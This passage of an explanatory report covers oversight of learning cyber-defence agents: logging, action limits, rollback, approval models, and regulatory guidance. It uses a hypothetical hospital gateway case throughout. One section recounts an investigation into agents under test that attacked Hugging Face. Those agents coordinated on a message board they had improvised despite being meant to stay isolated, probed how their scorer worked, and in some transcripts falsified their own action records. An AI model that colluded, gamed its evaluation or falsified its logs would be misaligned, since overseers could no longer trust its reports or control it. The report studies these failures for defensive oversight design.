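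Tholl and colleagues built a tool for this kind of inspection. At every step of training in CAGE 2, it records what the defender observed, the true state of the network, both sides' actions and the reward. A user can then compare what the defender observed with the true state. Users can work with the tool only after training has finished, and it doesn't let technical users look inside the policy. Tholl and colleagues don't report testing whether it helped anyone.

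*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) has the closest method to finding the moment of change at the hospital. It tracks how an agent's Q-values develop during training and identifies the experiences that changed them most. The agents in that study were attackers, and they were also tested in simulation.

Another approach is to train a decision tree, a chain of simple yes-or-no questions, to copy the network's choices. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a simple attempt at this, and reports that the agents' actions could be analysed but the behaviours in their learned policies could not be directly interpreted. A tree is easy to read, but it could match the network on ordinary traffic and still differ from it on the rare alerts that lead to an inquiry.

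*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that learns a model of cause and effect from past network data and turns it into a map of permitted steps. The map requires the defender to gather certain evidence before it takes a disruptive action. Two policies then assess the decision, one favoring a response and the other caution. A score combines the quality of the explanation, the amount of evidence and how closely the policies agree. If the score is low, the decision goes to a person.

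On a public dataset of attacks on connected devices, Zhang and colleagues report false alarms in 1.8% of cases, against 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. At the hospital, the required steps would let an investigator check whether the defender had looked for a routine scan before it isolated the gateway. The explanation score is less useful to her. It rises with evidence and agreement inside the system, so it measures something like the system's confidence, not whether a person understood the decision.

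### Whether explanations help analysts

The best field evidence comes from software that classifies files rather than defensive software that learns. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added explanations to a malware classifier that a working team of 11 analysts already used. The explanations ranked the features that most influenced the verdict on each suspicious file. The researchers recorded the analysts' clicks and decisions before and after adding them. The analysts didn't use the explanations much, and their decisions became no more accurate.

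Part of the reason may have been practical. The analysts did most of their work in one incident system, which showed the classifier's verdict, but the explanation was in another program. Nyre-Yu and colleagues considered the tool a failure for handling incidents, although another group of staff was interested in it. An investigator who has weeks might also get more from such a tool than an analyst with a queue of alerts. The study was too small to settle the matter, with eleven people in one organisation, but its strength is that they were doing their real jobs.

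Explanations can also make people too trusting. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), which surveyed 248 participants and interviewed 24, found that security analysts were willing to accept explained results even from less accurate software if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations in a simulated security centre influenced whether analysts relied on the software too much or remained sceptical. An analyst's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

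### What investigators recovered after the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The case shows how much outsiders can reconstruct when they have far better records than most operators keep, although it doesn't show how a hospital's defender would behave, since these agents weren't defenders.

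For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents’ actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had improvised in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

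In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Someone with only an event log would naturally have guessed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

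OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. To test the larger set that followed, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 and traced most of the others to an agent in the set. A hospital could test its defender's log the same way, by choosing 100 actions from its network equipment's records and checking that the log contains them.

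The transcripts also did not record the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated it from moments when an agent had happened to look up the time. In tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were wrong by hours.

More seriously, some agents had falsified their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they can't rule out subtler cases. A chain of hashes would not have prevented the falsification, because the entries were already false when the system stored them. The hospital therefore needs a second record that the defender can't write to, such as the gateway's own log of when it lost its connection.

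Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model or replay its decisions, because OpenAI's researchers had deactivated and encrypted it and could not access it themselves. They also don't know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. There was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

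Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and that it accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months. Counterfactual retraining addresses the same question for a defender. It is much cheaper for a small network than for a frontier model, so a hospital has good reason to prefer the small network if both defend it equally well.

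Records can also show what people overlooked. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the incident revealed that the company had missed several warning signs. The technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. At the hospital, the copy saved after the first intrusion would show that the defender was one bad outcome away from changing its response. That could help the patient prove negligence, so the hospital and the developer may both prefer not to have saved the copy.

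### Storage, privacy and exposure

Keeping past versions of the software need not be expensive. A neural network with 10 million weights takes up about 40 megabytes, so hourly copies for a year would need roughly 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A language model can be thousands of times larger, but if its weights don't change, the hospital needs to keep only one copy of them, along with every version of the notes. If the hospital rents the model, the supplier may later withdraw it, so the contract should oblige the supplier to keep the old model available for replay, preferably for as long as an injured person can sue. That could be many years, whereas the EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

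Privacy is a bigger concern in a hospital. The defender's observations may reveal which doctor logged in at night or include file names that contain patients' names. The hospital could keep only what the policy received, perhaps a count of alerts for each machine, which is enough for replay but not for checking whether the alerts were right. It could keep the raw traffic for a shorter period and extend that period whenever someone reports an incident. Replacing names with codes before the data reaches the defender would also help, since the policy would then learn from the same coded data that an investigator later replays.

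Logs of an attack can themselves be dangerous. Hugging Face's logs, for example, contained stolen credentials. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company analysed the logs with an openly available model on its own hardware, so the credentials never left its systems.

A saved policy is also valuable to attackers, who could try thousands of approaches on a stolen copy until they found one it ignored. If they also had the update rule and the latest values, they could calculate how many staged intrusions would make the software act against the laboratory. The copies therefore need stronger protection than an ordinary log, and the hospital has good reason not to give them to everyone who asks for an explanation.

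An investigator could instead run replays on the hospital's premises and take away only the results. OpenAI's arrangement with METR was similar. But the organisation under investigation selects the data, and in that case the investigators received a nearly complete set only on their third visit. A court or regulator would need the power to demand any missing data.

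## Limits on learning and human supervision

Good records would help an investigator explain the June isolation, but limiting what the defender could learn, or what it could do without a person's agreement, might have prevented it. In January the hospital had roughly four arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it costs | Result at the June scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | The policy that passed the test is the one that acts | Protection weakens as attackers find new methods | The defender waits, as in January |
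| Scheduled updates, each tested before release | Somebody has tested every policy that acts | New attacks go unanswered until the next update, and testing takes staff time | The defender waits, unless an update changed its response and the test missed the change |
| Live learning within fixed action limits | A ceiling on what any learned policy can do | Nobody tests each new policy, and attackers may exploit the limits | The policy selects isolation, but the limit blocks it |
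| Unrestricted live learning | The quickest adaptation | There is no test and no ceiling | The defender isolates the gateway |

A hospital that freezes its defender for years takes a considerable risk, given how much retraining helped KEEP in simulation. Scheduled updates reduce that risk but leave a delay. With quarterly updates and two weeks of testing, the defender would respond to a new attack method an average of about two months after it appeared, though a developer can send an emergency update sooner.

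A developer that retrains on data from many customers also gives less weight to two intrusions at one hospital, which makes staged intrusions less effective. But a bad lesson that passes the test reaches every customer at once. Releasing each update to a few customers first would limit the damage.

### Action limits

An action limit works best as a separate program between the policy and the network. The policy selects an action, the program checks it against written rules, and only permitted actions go through. Learning can't change the rules, because they aren't part of the policy. The hospital might use these:

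- The defender may not isolate any machine on the clinical list, which includes the laboratory gateway.
- It may isolate at most five machines an hour.
- Every isolation ends after 15 minutes unless a person extends it.
- It has no passwords for machines that belong to other organisations.

The password rule is the strongest, since the defender can't use access it doesn't have. The 15-minute rule is a compromise. A short gap in blood results is usually harmless, but if nobody is awake to extend the isolation, a real intruder gets back in.

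Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises against relying on instructions alone to impose such rules on a language-model agent. Agents on long tasks compress their earlier context and may lose a constraint as they do, so the agency recommends repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls.

A defensive agent that picks from a fixed list of actions is easier for the people writing its rules to limit than one that writes its own commands. But the fixed list also makes it harder to adapt the agent to new threats. Researchers at West Point count the list as a weakness because adding a new response means changing the agent's architecture (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*).

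Blocking one action on one machine may not protect the service, because the defender could still isolate the network switch that connects the gateway, or restart the gateway every two minutes. The person who writes the rules therefore has to know what each service depends on. According to ITPro, Chismon wants research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low risk. He suggests, among other ideas, having AI analyse a program to establish every network call it could ever make.

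Limits can also distort what the software learns. Suppose the policy selects isolation, the limit blocks it, and an intruder does damage. If the software records −12 for isolating, it learns that isolation fails, even though the machine was never isolated. The limiting program therefore has to report which action took place. A more basic problem is that attackers will want to work from machines they know the defender can't isolate. The hospital can partly make up for this by letting the defender increase logging on the gateway and call an analyst.

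### Trial running and rollback

In *shadow mode*, a new policy receives the same observations as the current one and records what it would do, but only the current policy acts. In the hospital case, the policy learned in spring would record "isolate" at the June scan, while the January policy would wait. An analyst could then investigate the difference while the gateway stayed connected.

One of the NATO group's arrangements allows this kind of trial by running the learning functions without letting them affect behaviour. But the trial doesn't show what an action would have led to, because nobody carries it out and attackers don't react to it. The trial may also be too short to include a real intrusion. If intrusions come twice a year on average, a month's trial has about an 85% chance of including none. Even 100 false alarms without a wrong choice would only suggest, with 95% confidence,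 that the error rate on false alarms is below about 3%.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier state. Rolling back an action might mean reconnecting the gateway, while rolling back the policy means reinstalling an earlier version. Software can do both automatically if it has a trigger outside the defender. At the hospital, it might work like this:

1. A monitor counts blood results as they arrive.
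2. If none arrive for ten minutes after an isolation, the monitor reconnects the gateway.
3. It reinstalls the last policy that a person approved.
4. It pauses learning and calls an analyst.

Without the pause, a defender would keep learning from the same spring records and might start isolating again. If an agent keeps notes, the rollback must also restore the old notes.

Some actions are hard to undo. Deleted files may have no backup, and reconnecting the gateway doesn't undo an injury. An attacker might also trigger the rollback by stopping the blood results, to regain a connection or restore a policy with a known weakness. The hospital may therefore want to allow only one automatic rollback before a person has to take over.

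### The medical device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves with more data. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another review.

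FDA guidance asks for three parts. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans:

- The *description of modifications* says what may change. The company might plan to retrain the software for new makes of scanner.
- The *modification protocol* says how the company will collect data, retrain, test and install each new version. For example, a version might have to find at least 92% of strokes in 1,000 scans that played no part in its training, and do no worse than before on older scanners.
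- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

If a retrained version finds only 90% of strokes, the company records the failure and keeps the old version. If the company wants the software to also look for tumours, that change is outside the plan and needs a new review. Under the guidance, the company should also say whether the software will make the changes automatically and whether versions will differ between sites, so something like live learning isn't ruled out.

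A developer could write a similar plan for the hospital's defender. The plan might let the defender require anywhere between three and six alerts before isolating an office computer, but never let it isolate a clinical machine. Each new policy would have to pass tests with past attacks and routine scans. With any software, setting the pass mark before seeing the results stops a developer from lowering the standard to suit a new version.

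The stroke test would be much less informative for a defender, however. Strokes don't change to avoid detection, so 1,000 unseen scans can be a fair sample of next year's patients, but attackers choose their methods. If a defender stops 99% of the attacks in its test, an attacker who finds one that it misses can use that attack every time. The plan should therefore include people who try to defeat each new policy, and it should set an expiry date for their results.

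Keeping the old version after a failed test is safer for stroke software than for defensive software. Old stroke software will probably find strokes about as well as it did last month, while an old defender may be getting worse every week. The defender's developer has to worry about deliberately misleading training data as well as honest labelling mistakes. Doctors should know what a device's plan allows, but publishing the defender's list of protected machines would help attackers. An outside assessor and the hospital could see the full plan without it being published.

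### Approval, monitoring and no review

People can supervise the defender's actions in three ways:

- With approval before action, or *human in the loop*, the defender does nothing until a person agrees.
- With monitoring, or *human on the loop*, the defender acts while a person watches and can intervene.
- With no review, or *human out of the loop*, the defender acts and nobody checks the individual action, though someone may audit a sample later.

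*Security Autonomy Matrix* regards the point at which a system no longer needs approval before acting as the biggest jump in authority. It also quotes Jim Reavis, co-founder of the Cloud Security Alliance, suggesting that one system might have different levels of autonomy for different actions. That would suit the hospital, which could let the defender isolate an office computer without approval but require approval for the gateway.

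Approval works only if people have time to give it. If the software requests approval 60 times in an eight-hour shift, a lone analyst has eight minutes per request and no time for other work. Monitoring avoids that bottleneck, but someone has to be able to step in before the harm becomes serious. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid, where software may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Nobody can supervise that as it happens, so they argue that people exercise their authority in advance, by designing limits on the software. In their example, the software doesn't act on the physical switching equipment without human authorisation.

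The delay to blood results builds up over minutes and hours, so monitoring can work better at the hospital than on the grid. Someone must still be watching and able to reconnect the gateway.

The hospital should name these people before it connects the defender. In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC advises organisations to settle who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The people the hospital names should also have the power and the incentive to intervene. A named owner who can't change the clinical list would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. It would help if someone from the blood laboratory's customers, such as a senior doctor, had a say in what goes on that list.

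### When approval is worth waiting for

An invented example shows how much the right form of supervision depends on the machine being isolated. Suppose waiting for approval costs £50,000 if the attack is real, because the intruder does more damage in the meantime, and isolating an office computer needlessly costs £4,000. For now, assume reviewers always decide correctly and their time costs nothing.

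If p is the share of alerts that are real, acting alone costs (1 − p) × £4,000 per alert on average, and waiting costs p × £50,000. Acting alone is cheaper when

p > 4,000 / (4,000 + 50,000)

which is about 7%. If a needless isolation costs £200,000, as it might when it cuts off the laboratory, the figure is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%. At the hospital's original rate of one real intrusion in six, the defender should isolate the office computer by itself but wait for approval at the gateway.

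Real reviewers make mistakes. They may approve a needless isolation, so that the hospital pays for the review and still suffers the interruption. They may also reject a necessary one, allowing the attack to continue. If each such rejection costs £500,000, it becomes cheaper for the software to act without review once the share of real alerts exceeds the value in the table.

| Reviewers | Needless isolation costs £4,000 | Needless isolation costs £200,000 |
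|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 7% | 80% |
| Approve 30% of false alarms | 5% | 74% |
| Approve 30% of false alarms and reject 10% of real attacks | 3% | 60% |
| Approve 90% of false alarms | 1% | 29% |

Reviewers who approve almost everything add little but delay, so their approval is worth waiting for in far fewer cases. But even poor reviewers can be worthwhile for a critical machine. If one alert in six is real and isolating the machine needlessly costs £200,000, reviewers who approve isolation for every real alert need to catch only 5% of false alarms to justify the wait. A hospital could estimate its reviewers' error rates by occasionally giving them test alerts whose cause it already knows.

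Fast rollback also strengthens the case for letting the software act alone. If the hospital can reconnect the gateway quickly enough to cut the cost of a needless isolation from £200,000 to £8,000, acting alone becomes cheaper at probabilities above 14%. Monitoring would then be better than approval at one in six, provided a short interruption really costs that little.

The calculation can also go wrong if the hospital counts only its own losses. Suppose it would bear £4,000 of the £200,000, and patients and the laboratory would bear the rest. It would then let the defender act alone at the gateway, since one in six is well above 7%. When everyone's losses are counted, that choice costs an average of about £167,000 per alert, while waiting for a perfect reviewer costs about £8,000. Liability rules that make the hospital or the developer pay for outside harm would reduce the difference between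 their own losses and the total.

The share of alerts that are real isn't stable either. An attacker could flood the hospital with false alarms until tired reviewers approve or reject everything. Live learning adds to the problem if the defender starts sending reviewers more or fewer events without anyone noticing. The hospital should review the figures for each machine regularly instead of choosing a form of supervision once, in January.

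### What official guidance recommends

In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and consider whether simplifying or dropping a repetitive task would be less risky than giving it to an agent. In its summary, the NCSC says organisations should start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks.

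Isolating a gateway that carries blood results is not a low-risk task, so a hospital that followed this advice would not yet let an agent do it alone. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that the guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models, so a small reinforcement learner is largely outside its scope. The advice to give software as little access as possible makes sense for both kinds of software.

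The NCSC followed with its own interim advice on 20 August, and formal guidance will eventually replace it (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, document the red lines it must not cross, and keep protected logs. It also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to watch.

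The interim advice is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. That isn't enough for a defender, because stopping the software after it has isolated the gateway leaves the gateway isolated and the rest of the network without its defender. The hospital needs to decide beforehand what state the network should return to and which simpler protection takes over.

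In a post of 21 September that is more specifically about defence, Chismon argues that attackers get a clear signal of success, for example when malware contacts its controller, but defensive work often has no such signal (reported in Alexander Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defensive software that learns needs that signal for its reward, so the lack of one affects its training as well as its supervision. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

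In his framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating the laboratory gateway affects only one machine and is easy to reverse, but the machine is critical and the impact can be severe. Live learning mainly affects predictability, so an action that seemed acceptable in January could become too risky by May without any change to the network. The hospital would have to repeat the assessment as the defender learned.

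Chismon says agentic defence is not ready to be relied on. The NCSC's work on Cyber Shield may be consistent with that view, because the agency plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved problems as part of the same effort. Chismon's assessment suggests, though, that Cyber Shield's early agents should mostly advise people.

Dotterrer and colleagues call the general problem a *control deficit*, a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They describe four causes that reinforce each other:

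1. The agents have technical weaknesses, such as training in unrealistic simulators, and attackers can manipulate them.
2. Staff don't trust agents they can't understand or predict.
3. Organisations therefore delay using them, so policymakers lack the experience to write good rules.
4. Attackers use the same technology anyway, which leaves defenders less time to fix the weaknesses.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on the judgment of some anonymous experts and a small team at a military institute that met weekly for three months. The team presents it as interpretation and doesn't measure how strongly one cause affects another. Trial runs could weaken the third link, because an organisation can learn how an agent would behave without first trusting it to act.

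### Attackers accept no such limits

The strongest objection to these restrictions is that attackers don't have to follow them. A criminal's agent doesn't wait for approval or test its updates first. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that defenders must choose between deploying agents they can't adequately oversee and delaying while adversaries "face no comparable constraint".

Recent evidence strengthens this objection. The West Point paper cites a benchmark of multi-stage attacks on which a leading model had never succeeded, but that result is already a poor guide to what attackers' models can do. In later tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-protected company network in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately included a way in (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive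 Capabilities*). In September, Alexander Martin wrote that nobody had seen a large rise in attacks, but by November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted ones, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

These tests, however, don't show how attackers would do against a real organisation. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. IBTimes UK also reports that the attacks since September exploited known weaknesses, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. Haigh advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need it, fixing vulnerabilities within hours, and being able to isolate compromised machines while critical services continue. Most of this advice is familiar, and none of it requires defensive software that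 learns.

Fast, automatic attacks are also older than today's AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from network to network in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier for the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs says that attackers face limits too, because one whose agent scans the wrong target may be exposed and arrested. That argument is weak when the attacker lives in a country that won't make the arrest. His more useful suggestion is that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested rollback, and keep human approval for actions with broad or uncertain effects.

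The objection also conflates how fast a defender responds with how fast it learns. A defender with a frozen policy can isolate a machine just as quickly as one that learns, so fast attacks are a reason to let a defender act without approval, but not to let it learn without limits. Attacks that mostly reuse known weaknesses are not yet good evidence that new methods appear too quickly for a developer to retrain and test the software.

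Faster attacks make waiting more expensive, and the hospital should take that into account. At the gateway, where one alert in six is real and a needless isolation costs £200,000, the cost of waiting during a real attack would have to rise from £50,000 to £1 million before letting the software act alone became cheaper than asking a perfect reviewer. For an office computer, letting it act alone is already much cheaper. A hospital worried about faster attacks on the gateway would do better to shorten the wait, for instance by having someone on call who knows what the machine carries.
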